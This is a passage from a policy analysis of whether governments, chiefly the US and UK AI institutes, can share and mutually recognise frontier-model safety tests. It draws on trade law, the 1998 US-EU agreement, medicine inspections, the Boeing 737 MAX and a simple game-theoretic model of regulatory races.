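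CAISI and UK AISI may share only some interests. CAISI worked alone when it assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST, it also measured the model's software engineering, its censorship in four languages and how widely people had downloaded it, while the joint assessment covers only hacking. Shortly before the joint assessment came out, UK AISI said it also intended to test Kimi K3 on its own tasks once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so outsiders can repeat at least the ExploitBench part of the joint assessment.

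### What two governments can exchange more easily than ten

Shared tests of dangerous abilities depend on material that the institutes cannot publish. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the two institutes should give to the wider Network. She recommends sharing information by default if it contains no company secrets or sensitive research and if a leak could neither advance AI capabilities nor endanger national security. Evaluation standards and testing software meet both conditions.

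If either answer is unclear, she recommends deciding case by case. This group includes detailed testing methods and results that the institutes share after a model's release. If either answer is yes, she recommends that the institutes withhold the information from the Network for now, though they might share it bilaterally with trusted allies. This group includes access to unreleased models, test results from before release and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Her sorting is a tentative judgement that isn't based on actual leaks, but it explains why two close allies might share more with each other than with the whole Network.

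Private test questions lose their value if they reach a developer's training data, because a model can then score well from memory. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private hacking tasks than on its public ones, which might reflect this effect, although it had too few tasks to be sure. The risk of a leak grows with each government that holds the questions. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 4% with two governments (1 − 0.98²) and about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The real figures are unknown, and a less experienced institute might well be more likely to leak them.

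Hazardous findings raise a different problem, because a leak could help an attacker directly. Thurnherr points out that even the methods used to draw out dangerous abilities in testing could help someone misuse a model, and that results can show a malicious group which lines of research are promising. Britain's 2024 biology findings are probably hazardous in this way. The institutes wrote that they worked together on interpreting their findings, so the American team may have seen results that were not made public.

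Sharing company secrets depends more on the developer's consent than on the number of governments involved. For its biological work, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and versions of its models with some protections removed. The US and UK institutes both have voluntary agreements with OpenAI, so the company already trusts each of them with some confidential material. For ten institutes to work on the same terms, OpenAI would have to trust eight more. Thurnherr warns that a developer who thinks an institute shares too widely may stop cooperating if no law compels it to provide material.

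These advantages don't depend on having only two parties. The United States and Britain already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Canada plan to use the same route for AI. Their renewed partnership of October 2026, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), provides for information-sharing "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Such exchanges may be easier among five governments that have secure channels than between two that lack them.

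Thurnherr warns that close sharing could also create a research "monoculture", in which institutes stop duplicating each other's work and nobody notices a flaw in the common method. It could also cause lock-in, where a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. The o1 tests illustrate the first risk. If both institutes had used only Cybench in December 2024, they would have reported that o1 led every other model they tested, without knowing that it fell behind Sonnet on the easier British tasks.

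## What it would take to accept another country's test results

Even if British and American testers matched their methods perfectly, neither government would have to act on the other's results. To create that obligation, they would need mutual recognition, in which each government accepts the other's test results or certificates for its own legal purposes. Each country would need a legal requirement, such as a test before sale, and a rule that a result from the other country can satisfy it.

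Under mutual recognition, a regulator could not order a second test just because the first took place abroad, and a developer could plan its release on that basis. This goes further than trust between colleagues. A British tester who skips a week of testing after reading an American report is relying on the American result, but she can ignore the next report if she likes.

### From exchanging results to accepting foreign rules

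Governments can go part of the way toward accepting another country's test results. The table lists the possible steps from weakest to strongest. In its example, Britain requires a test before a developer can sell a model there, and American testers have already examined the model.

| Step | What Britain does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging results | Reads the American report and draws its own conclusions | A secure way to share information |
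| Mapping frameworks | Publishes a table of which American practices correspond to which British ones | Two written frameworks |
| Accepting test reports | Uses the American measurements and decides for itself whether the model passes | Comparable methods, detailed reports and a British requirement |
| Accepting testing bodies | Lets approved American bodies test against British rules, and honours their certificates | A way to approve and monitor those bodies |
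| Treating requirements as equivalent | Admits any model that meets American rules | American rules that protect people equally well, and officials who enforce them |

Only the last three steps are forms of recognition. Suppose Britain allows a model to solve at most 35 of 100 hacking tasks without extra safeguards, the United States allows 50, and a model solves 40. If Britain accepts American test reports, British officials apply their own limit to the American result and fail the model. If Britain accepts American testing bodies, an American body fails the model for the British market and passes it for the American one. If Britain treats American requirements as equivalent, the model can be sold in Britain. The British government would take this last step only if it thought the two limits gave about the same protection.

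A country that accepts foreign testing bodies also needs someone to check them. In many industries, a national accreditation body inspects laboratories and certifiers, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another through two networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that these networks could support mutual recognition for AI, but that governments and industry must first extend them to cover it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, has separate indicators for membership of an IAF or ILAC arrangement and for signing a memorandum on AI with another country. The separation is sensible because a country can sign memoranda without having anyone qualified to certify a model.

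Most bilateral AI agreements are meant to help countries exchange results and methods. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* allows the two countries to exchange information on evaluations and coordinate their work on "interoperable guidelines and standards" for them. Australia's agreement with Britain also includes sharing best practices for testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). No government appears to have agreed to accept another's tests of a frontier model.

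### The mapping between the United States and Singapore

The United States and Singapore have gone further than exchange. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with those of AI Verify. The NIST framework is voluntary advice to organisations on managing the risks of AI. AI Verify is a set of technical tests and checks on company procedures that organisations can apply to their own systems. In *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) calls the crosswalk the first joint mapping either government had completed with another.

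A company can look up a NIST recommendation in the crosswalk and find the AI Verify checks that bear on it. In the first version, NIST (2023) matched its heading on policies and procedures for AI risk to items on transparency, safety, fairness and several other principles. A second crosswalk, from NIST (2025), covers generative AI and matches a single AI Verify item, Accountability 9.10.1, to 19 of NIST's suggested actions. A company's records from completing this item may help with those actions, but completing it doesn't show that the company has carried out all 19.

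*Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), found that the first version of the crosswalk matched AI Verify's procedures but left out its technical tests, because NIST's framework had no tests to match them with. FPF considers the crosswalk a step towards using the frameworks interchangeably across borders, and it may well spare companies from documenting the same work twice. But AI Verify gives no pass or fail, and because companies use both frameworks voluntarily, there was no American requirement for a Singaporean result to satisfy.

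### Laws that a foreign result could satisfy

The stronger steps face the same obstacle. Countries can recognize each other's test results only if both legally require the tests, and most tests of frontier models are not required by law.

The EU comes closest. Under Article 39 of its AI Act, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of "notified bodies", the organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, a foreign body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". The EU would therefore be accepting foreign testing bodies, but those bodies would apply European rules, not their own. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reprints an official explanatory passage that links the article to the EU's commitments under world trade law.

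Article 39 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, a provider needs a conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) defines this as demonstrating whether a product, process or other subject fulfils specified requirements. For uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part. Notified bodies do take part in assessments for biometrics, especially where the provider has not fully applied recognised standards, and for products such as machinery and medical devices. An American or British body could stand in for a European one only in cases like these.

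The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Developers must evaluate the most capable of these models themselves, and the European Commission supervises the developers and can obtain access to the models. General-purpose models don't need a notified body's certificate, so Article 39 gives foreign institutes no role in assessing them. A developer could include UK AISI's findings in its evidence, but the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to accept them.

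In the United States, federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. An Illinois law, under which audits begin in 2028, could eventually create an American requirement that a foreign result might satisfy. Much would depend on what the auditors have to check. A British measurement of a model's hacking skill would be useful in an audit of the model's abilities, but much less so in an audit of whether the developer followed its own safety plan. Illinois also did not sign the 2024 memorandum, and a non-binding federal promise would not commit state officials to accept British results.

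Testing is also voluntary in Britain, which has no statute on frontier AI. The two governments whose institutes have worked together most closely therefore have no national test requirement to waive for each other, and better technical agreement would not create one.

The EU could unilaterally accept American evaluations, even though the United States has no test to waive in return. This would save European officials work but would not give European developers easier access to the American market. A government could also create a testing requirement through its own purchasing, without a new statute. If the British and American governments each bought only models that either of the two institutes had tested, each would be accepting the other's tests, though only for its own contracts.

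### What Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026

In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments said on 13 October that they would collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

The two governments hope to recognise security practices, such as a way of protecting a model from theft. A standard would describe the practice, and both governments could then acknowledge it as good and encourage companies to adopt it. The text doesn't mention accepting a test result, approving a testing body or satisfying a legal requirement. Interoperable standards also need not be identical. The governments' only plan for common international standards is to identify priorities for future cooperation.

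Evaluations come under a separate heading, technical cooperation. The governments intend to establish regular exchanges on evaluation methods, but they promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities", which could mean parallel tests instead of shared ones. The partnership is therefore about exchanging information and developing standards, and neither government would have to accept anything the other's institute found.

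To accept each other's test results, the governments would have had to specify which institute's reports count, for which requirement, and under what conditions. Canada has experience with such terms. Its trade agreement with the EU, part of which Lewik reproduces, refers to a separate protocol on the "Mutual Acceptance of the Results of Conformity Assessment".

The new standards could still help later if Canada and the UK both made an AI security standard compulsory, because they would then have the matching requirements that recognition needs. Their national standards bodies already have a channel for this kind of work, as they extended their cooperation agreement to 2028 in February 2026, according to BSI's *Canada–UK standards bodies extend cooperation to 2028* (2026).

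### What world trade law requires

For goods, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) already obliges members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments, including tests, whenever possible. Under Article 6, this applies even if the foreign procedures differ from their own, as long as they are satisfied that these give equivalent assurance. Members may first want to consult about whether the foreign testers are competent, and accreditation counts as evidence that they are. The agreement encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but doesn't oblige them to sign any.

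Countries can also comply with the WTO agreement without recognition agreements. WTO (2014) reprints a list of approaches to accepting foreign results, written by the committee that oversees the WTO agreement. They include accepting a foreign result unilaterally and relying on a supplier's own declaration that its product meets the rules.

The standard of "equivalent assurance" is looser than the argument for bilateral AI agreements assumes. A government could accept that two institutes' methods both reliably identify dangerous models even if the institutes used different hacking tasks and software. Matching methods make this easier to show but are not necessary. But the importing government decides whether it is satisfied, and after the 9.4-point gap between the British and American reading scores in the 2024 pilot, a regulator would have had good reason to reject the other country's results.

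A conformity assessment also requires a regulation or standard that sets out what the model must achieve. Without one, a report that a model solved 40 of 100 tasks is only a measurement. In their reports on frontier models, the institutes have avoided judging whether a model meets such requirements.

The larger problem is that the TBT Agreement covers products but not services. A robot or medical device with a model inside is a product. Paying to send questions to a model on the developer's own servers looks much more like buying a service, and the leading American companies sell most of their models this way. A model that customers download falls somewhere in between, and WTO members have not settled whether such digital deliveries are goods or services. The duty to accept foreign test results therefore probably does not cover the usual way of selling a frontier model.

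A second treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), allows governments to recognise foreign licences and certificates but does not require them to. Its recognition provision concerns the approval of service suppliers, such as banks or architects, so it fits a licence for an AI company better than a test of one model.

Trade law could still put some pressure on governments that insist on repeating tests. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, discuss the WTO's "necessity test" for trade restrictions, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. They use it to defend import controls on AI, though they admit that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI. But a developer's home government could use the same test to argue that a foreign regulator should have accepted a reliable foreign report,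 because that would have been less restrictive than ordering a new test. The regulator would have a strong reply, because the WTO's main treaties on goods and services (GATT and GATS) let states take measures they consider necessary for their essential security, and testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is an obvious example.

### Certifying countries instead of models

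Trager and colleagues propose that governments set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, rather than accept foreign tests one model at a time. The organization would check whether a country had written agreed minimum standards into its law and could enforce them. The country's own regulator would continue to license and inspect its companies.

Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to get certified. Participating states would ban imports of products that depended on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions itself to get its certificate. If one of ten participating countries then kept buying from an uncertified supplier, it would risk losing its certificate, and with it free trade in AI with the other nine, whereas under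 an ordinary agreement those nine would have to find the political will to punish it.

The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how these bodies monitor whether jurisdictions adopt the recommended rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. The anti-money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), also assesses how well a country's system achieves 11 desired outcomes. An AI version could check how well a regulator performs as well as what rules it has.

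This approach has two advantages over accepting individual test results. The importing country does not have to review every new model, which would help if developers released updates every few weeks. The approach also protects secrets, because the home regulator handles the model and foreign officials see only how the regulator works. Small countries without a regulator could ask the international body to inspect companies for them.

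But importing countries would have to trust foreign officials more. British experts can read an American test report and object to its method. If Britain instead accepts that the United States is a certified jurisdiction, British officials may never see the report, and they depend on American officials being willing to act against an important American company. Trager and colleagues suggest that states could also assess each other directly, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it reviews whether other countries can enforce aviation standards. Two governments could start doing this without a new international organisation. Trager and colleagues are warier of requiring a country to let the international body or a leading state monitor its companies as a condition of trade. This would be controversial and might make the international certificate less attractive.

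Trager and colleagues support the plan with the record of the regimes it is modeled on. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a vast increase in passengers, and the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures show that such regimes can last and attract members, but not how much of the improvement the regimes caused. Aircraft and navigation also got much better after 1944, and a country can comply with the FATF's recommendations while money laundering continues. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

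The plan also depended on a forecast by Trager and colleagues, who thought it likely in 2023 that countries would combine licensing of AI companies with legal liability for harm within a few years. As of October 2026, neither the US federal government nor Britain licenses frontier developers. An international body would therefore have no such licensing systems to certify, just as neither country has compulsory tests for the other to recognise.

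### Weeks saved and errors missed

The time saved by accepting another country's test results depends on how governments would otherwise organise their tests. UK AISI has said that a deep evaluation can take several weeks. Suppose five governments each require a four-week test before a developer may release a model. If they test one after another, the developer waits 20 weeks. If four accept the fifth's result, the developer waits four weeks.

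If all five governments test at the same time, the developer waits four weeks whether or not they recognise each other's results, so recognition saves it only labour. If it assigns three employees to help each test team, five tests take 60 person-weeks and one takes 12. Recognition also saves the governments the work of four test teams, which may matter more because few people have the skills to run the tests.

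Recognizing another country's test results is more valuable when developers release models often. If governments tested one after another, a developer with four releases a year would face 80 weeks of testing for each year's releases, so the governments would have to test simultaneously, accept each other's results or let some releases go untested.

Full recognition may also be too much to expect, because some questions depend on a country's language and law. Some prompts in the Network's language tests, for example, did not fit Canadian law. If three of the four weeks of testing cover common risks and each of the five governments needs one week for its own language and law, the governments could share the common part. Done in sequence, the tests would take eight weeks (3 + 5 × 1) instead of 20, which is still most of the time that full recognition would save.

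Repeated tests catch errors, which is an argument against cutting them. Singapore's faulty first score in the 2024 pilot was discovered because other institutes had tested the same model. Suppose that a single test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If five teams test the model and err independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). If the other four governments accept the first result without testing, the chance remains 20%. Saving 16 weeks does not seem worth it if the extra risk is that large.

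Five teams that use the same method will not make independent mistakes, though. Suppose half of the 20% comes from a blind spot in the method, such as a type of attack that none of its tasks covers. Every team with that method misses the ability in those cases, so the chance that all of them miss it can't fall below 10%. A second test lowers it from 20% to about 11%, and three more lower it by only about one further percentage point. In this example, only a different method could remove the rest of the risk.

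Repeating tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags a safe model as dangerous 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of five tests will flag it about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If five governments each run a test and any of them can block a release, the extra tests will miss fewer dangerous models but delay more safe ones.

A sensible compromise would be for two institutes to test each model with different methods and for the other three governments to accept their findings. Testing one after the other would take eight weeks instead of 20, and if the two methods failed independently, the chance of both missing the ability would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The institutes would need to agree on what to detect and how to report it, but it would be better for some of their tasks and tools to differ. Joint testing tends to remove such differences,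 so governments that want to rely on each other's tests have a reason to keep some of them.

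## How mutual recognition has worked in other industries

Many governments already accept foreign tests of products that are easier to assess than AI models. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements, most often for telecommunications equipment, electronics and medicine factories. Governments rarely report how well these agreements work. The United States and the European Union have a fuller record than most, with one success, several failures and one disaster.

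### The agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States*, which took four years to negotiate, covers six sectors. If a French laboratory wants to certify radio transmitters for the American market, European authorities propose it, and the American side has 60 days to confirm it or contest its competence with evidence. Once the laboratory is listed, American regulators must accept its certificates without further tests. The laboratory applies American rules, because neither side accepts the other's standards as equivalent to its own.

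Each government must give the other 60 days' notice of most changes to its rules. Either can still pull a dangerous product from its market, but it must explain why within 15 days. If a government doubts a foreign laboratory's competence and the joint committees cannot settle the matter within short deadlines, it can have the laboratory suspended.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
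| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Recreational craft | Out of operation since 2006 |
| Medicine factories | Not working in 2016; revived in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Not working in 2016 |

The two working sectors covered only about a fifth of the trade that the agreement's supporters had expected, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues.

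Mutual recognition of electrical safety testing failed because the US and Europe disagreed about who would inspect the laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires independent testing of electrical equipment for workplaces. Under the agreement, OSHA was to rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories on site, but the European Commission (2003) complained that OSHA insisted on doing this itself. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) cites this refusal as a reason for suspending Europe's obligations, after what it calls numerous consultations. Both accounts are European, and OSHA may have seen its legal duties differently.

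The United States also had less to gain from the bargain than Europe did. European laboratories would have gained entry to a market with compulsory independent testing. In Europe, manufacturers could declare their own electrical products safe, so an American laboratory's report mattered only if someone challenged a product. EHS Today's *OSHA Will Not Adopt EU's SDoC System* reports that OSHA later refused a European request to accept manufacturers' declarations too.

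Negotiators had tried to prevent such a failure by linking the sectors. Telecommunications equipment could leave its two-year trial period only once a representative number of laboratories had won recognition for electrical safety. Telecommunications went ahead anyway, and mutual recognition for electrical safety still failed. The US–UK technology memorandum of 2025 is similarly tied to progress on an economic deal.

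The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) explained that the United States and the European Community planned to exchange reports on medical device manufacturers' quality systems and on some products. Under their agreement (European Community and United States, 1999), routine use could begin only after a period of confidence-building, followed by an assessment of whether each side's testing bodies were equivalent. Correia de Brito and colleagues find that recognition takes a lot of specialists' time and requires lasting trust in the other side's system, which takes longer to build where the checks are more intrusive. They don't blame a single cause when agreements like this one fail.

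Even successful agreements seem to have modest effects on trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between countries' rules, which this type of agreement leaves in place. Likewise, an AI developer facing two different laws would still have to comply with both, even if it needed only one set of tests.

### Medicine factories

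Medicine regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, which includes hygiene, equipment and records. The United States and the EU revived their agreement on these inspections in March 2017, according to RAPS's *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections Adds 4 More*.

This time, the US and EU regulators audited each other before relying on each other's inspections. The European Commission confirmed in June 2017 that FDA inspections were equivalent to European ones. The FDA had a bigger job, because each of the 28 EU countries had its own inspectorate, with its own organisation and governance. FDA investigators watched each inspectorate inspect a factory, according to the agency's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership* in American Pharmaceutical Review.

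According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the FDA took five years to assess all 28 inspectorates, or about one every two months. It must therefore have started well before the 2017 agreement. It recognised the last inspectorate, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, more than 20 years after the original agreement. Missing the deadline four days later would have allowed the deal to be terminated, according to RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* (2019).

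The FDA started to rely on the first eight of the 28 EU inspectorates on 1 November 2017, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Takes Step Toward Additional Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Inspections*. By April 2019 it relied on 24, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* (2019). The regulators also kept the scope narrow at first, and gave themselves until July 2022 to consider adding vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

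The agreement immediately saved some work because companies could stop retesting American-made medicines on import into the EU (Brennan, 2019, *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections*). Belgium's medicines regulator expected it to free inspectors for other sites (FAMHP, 2019, *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*).

*MRA EU-USA* (2019), from ECA Academy, a training organisation for drug manufacturers, left open whether the mutual recognition agreement would reduce the FDA's routine inspections in Europe, and by how much. Inspections before the approval of a new medicine would also need extra coordination. The evidence from 2019 shows that two regulators can learn to trust each other's inspectors, but it doesn't measure the benefit.

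### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an American aircraft can fly for European airlines, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate the certificate issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under an agreement in place since May 2011, the FAA does the main review. EASA then does a selective second review, focusing on new technology, unusual compliance problems and differences between American and European rules.

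Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and both approved it in March 2017. EASA had examined the new engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays, among other things. It had paid less attention to MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately pointed MCAS out to the agency as either new or critical.

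MCAS acted on data from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one read 15.3. That crash and a Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 346 people in total. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had underrated the severity of an unintended MCAS activation, which let the company analyze that failure less rigorously.

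After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency instructions to pilots on the day they came out. After the second, it stopped relying on the FAA and suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft. EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own investigation. It reviewed Boeing's changes to MCAS and also examined the rest of the flight control system, using its own pilots in flight tests and simulators.

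EASA's pilots found that some simulated failures played out differently from how Boeing had documented them. EASA also doubled the time Boeing assumed pilots would need to recognise certain problems, from half a second to one second, and raised the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly. It banned a type of precision approach because simulator tests did not fully support its safety. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). That was nearly true, but EASA partly used other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited access to Boeing's simulator, according to a footnote in its report.

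EASA had also approved the aircraft, so it had an interest in stressing what it had not been told. But it later discovered that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the tail's stabiliser without a command from the pilots. Wiring rules should have eliminated this risk, and EASA itself had chosen to examine those rules the first time. Better information from the FAA might therefore have led EASA to MCAS, but would not necessarily have exposed every fault.

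Ky told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had steadily reduced EASA's part in projects the FAA had approved, and that EASA would now act more independently. EASA kept using validation, and in January 2021 it was validating three more versions of the 737 MAX.

Two AI institutes could make the same mistake. Suppose a model might be dangerous in 20 areas, and American testers tell their British colleagues that five of them need attention. If the British retest only those five, they cannot discover a problem in the other 15. If they retest three of the five and pick two of the other 15 at random, they have a 2 in 15 (13%) chance of testing any particular area that the Americans overlooked. That chance is low, but the Americans and the developer can no longer predict which areas the British will test.

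### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Similar rules help mutual recognition but don't guarantee it. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases in which governments broadly accept goods made under each other's rules: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Canada and the United States had many of the same advantages, including proximity and heavy trade, but did not attempt anything similar. Britain and the US federal government do not yet have compulsory frontier AI tests to compare.

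A stable product also helps, though telecommunications is a partial exception. Phones change quickly, yet regulators have kept recognition going while regularly learning from one another, which Correia de Brito and colleagues consider indispensable. A likely reason is that the requirements change more slowly than the phones. A new phone must still stay within limits on radio interference, which a laboratory can measure with familiar instruments.

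In AI, the tests change as the models change. The Network's tests went from school maths questions to AI agents in less than a year. An audit on the scale of the FDA's would have taken longer than UK AISI has existed.

How quickly testing methods change affects whether an audit is worth the effort. Suppose Britain spends 60 person-weeks auditing the American institute, and each American report it then accepts saves 12 person-weeks of British testing. Britain recovers that time after five reports, or 15 months at four reports a year. If American methods change so much that Britain needs a new audit every year, it spends 60 person-weeks a year to save 48. Auditors should therefore concentrate on practices that last, such as how an institute checks new tests, trains its staff and keeps its records.

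Audited competence is the condition that the United States and Britain could meet soonest. Each has one institute to audit, whereas the FDA had 28 authorities to assess, and at the FDA's average pace an audit would take about two months. Each country's evaluators would watch the other's test a model from start to finish. The 2024 pilot with Llama was a step in this direction, but it compared results on easy questions. An audit would have to establish whether an institute can be trusted to test a dangerous model unsupervised. The developer would also have to agree, because watching such a test would expose its secrets to another government.

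A right to suspend recognition is easy to write into an agreement, and institutes with only a non-binding memorandum can stop relying on each other at any time. Making suspension useful is harder. EASA could keep the 737 MAX grounded while it investigated. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Regulators also need to notice the problem first, and a model's dangerous ability may be much harder to notice than a plane crash.

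The last condition is continued checking. The 1998 agreement requires authorities to audit their listed laboratories regularly and allows joint inspections. AI institutes could rerun some of each other's tests, but they test so few models that this would be slow to expose a careless partner. If one in ten American reports contained a serious error and Britain reran one in five, it would find an error in one report out of 50 on average, or one every five years at ten reports a year. Rerunning half would cut the average wait to two years but give up half of the saving. For frontier models, a safer approach is to repeat the most important parts of every test and accept the rest.

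### Recognising testers instead of results

A supporter of recognition could reply that governments could recognise testers, as they already do with laboratories, instead of approving each new test or result. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a competent testing laboratory needs, including trained staff, valid methods and proper records. National accreditation bodies, such as Britain's UKAS, check laboratories against it.

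ILAC is one of the two networks through which accreditation bodies review one another. It leaves the first evaluation, surveillance and re-evaluation to regional groups. UKAS is one of 90 bodies that have signed ILAC's recognition arrangement. Each signatory must recognise reports from laboratories the others have accredited, according to a presentation by Spain's accreditation body, ENAC. Laboratories can then test new products without a new agreement between governments.

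The laboratory arrangement suits the speed of AI development, but it differs less from the 1998 agreement than it seems to. That agreement also recognised the competence of testers, and its electrical safety part failed because the two sides could not agree on who should judge that competence. The medicines agreement is the better model because the FDA watched European inspectors at work before relying on them. The laboratory arrangement also relies on accreditation bodies' voluntary agreements. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that these create no obligations for governments, so a regulator could still reject an accredited foreign report unless its own law told it to accept one.

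Accreditation also works best where competent laboratories get the same result from the same test. An assessor could check that an AI institute keeps full logs, reads failed replies and compares its judge models with human markers. But two competent institutes could still report different scores, as the British and American teams did on the reading test in 2024. Governments that recognised each other's testers would still have to specify how much elicitation those testers must do.

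## Whether agreements prevent a race to the bottom

Two governments could accept each other's test results and still want to weaken their own rules. The fourth premise in the case for bilateral agreements is that relying on a partner's tests reduces this temptation, and with it the risk of a race to the bottom. Radaelli explains in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* that in such a race, countries that lose business and tax revenue to a laxer neighbour lower their own standards, and all of them end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

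The phrase "race to the bottom" is also used for competition between companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes developers who cut spending on safety to finish first, possibly to the point where winning is barely worth it. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but the paper suggests they avoid such a race because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for safety failures.

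An agreement between governments directly affects only competition between states. If Britain and the United States promise not to undercut each other, OpenAI and Anthropic will each still want to release their models first. The agreement could slow the companies only if it helped governments adopt or keep rules that bind both.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. The illustrative payoffs below combine safety, jobs and tax revenue into one number.

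| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 7 |
| A is lax | A gets 7, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 by being strict and 7 by being lax, because developers move to A. If B is lax, A gets −2 by being strict and 0 by being lax. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 0, though each would get 5 if both were strict, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

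A non-binding promise does not change these payoffs. A state that has promised to stay strict still gets 7 for breaking its word and 5 for keeping it, so it does better by keeping its word only if it values its reputation at more than 2.

Losing access to a strict partner's market can remove a state's incentive to undercut that partner. Suppose the strict state bars developers that have met only lax rules, and this lowers the lax state's payoff by *L*. If *L* is more than 2, the lax state's payoff of 7 − *L* is less than the 5 it would get by staying strict.

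This penalty doesn't guarantee that both states will be strict. A lax state has no strict rule to keep anyone out, so if both are lax, neither loses access, and each still prefers staying lax, which gives it 0, to being strict alone, which gives it −2. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be strict. If that probability is *p*, strict rules give A an average of 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), and lax rules give it (7 − *L*)*p*. Strict rules are better when *p* is greater than 2/*L*. If *L* is 3, A must be more than 67% sure that B will be strict, but if *L* is 8, it only needs to be more than 25% sure.

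A non-binding promise is more useful once market access is at stake, because each state then wants to be strict if it expects the other to be. Britain and the US federal government might need that reassurance. Neither requires frontier models to be tested, so they would have to become strict together.

Repeated dealings can also make a promise worth keeping. Suppose the states receive these payoffs every year, and if one breaks its promise, both are lax from the next year onwards. Breaking the promise brings 7 once and then nothing, while keeping it brings 5 every year. If a state values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, keeping the promise is better when 5/(1 − *d*) is greater than 7, which means *d* must be above about 0.29. If the cheating state receives 7 for two years before its partner reacts, *d* must be above about 0.53.

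If a state quietly stopped enforcing a law, its partner might not notice, although it would notice an open repeal at once. Joint testing would do little to expose the lapse, because it examines models, not how well a government enforces its rules.

### Losing business to a third country

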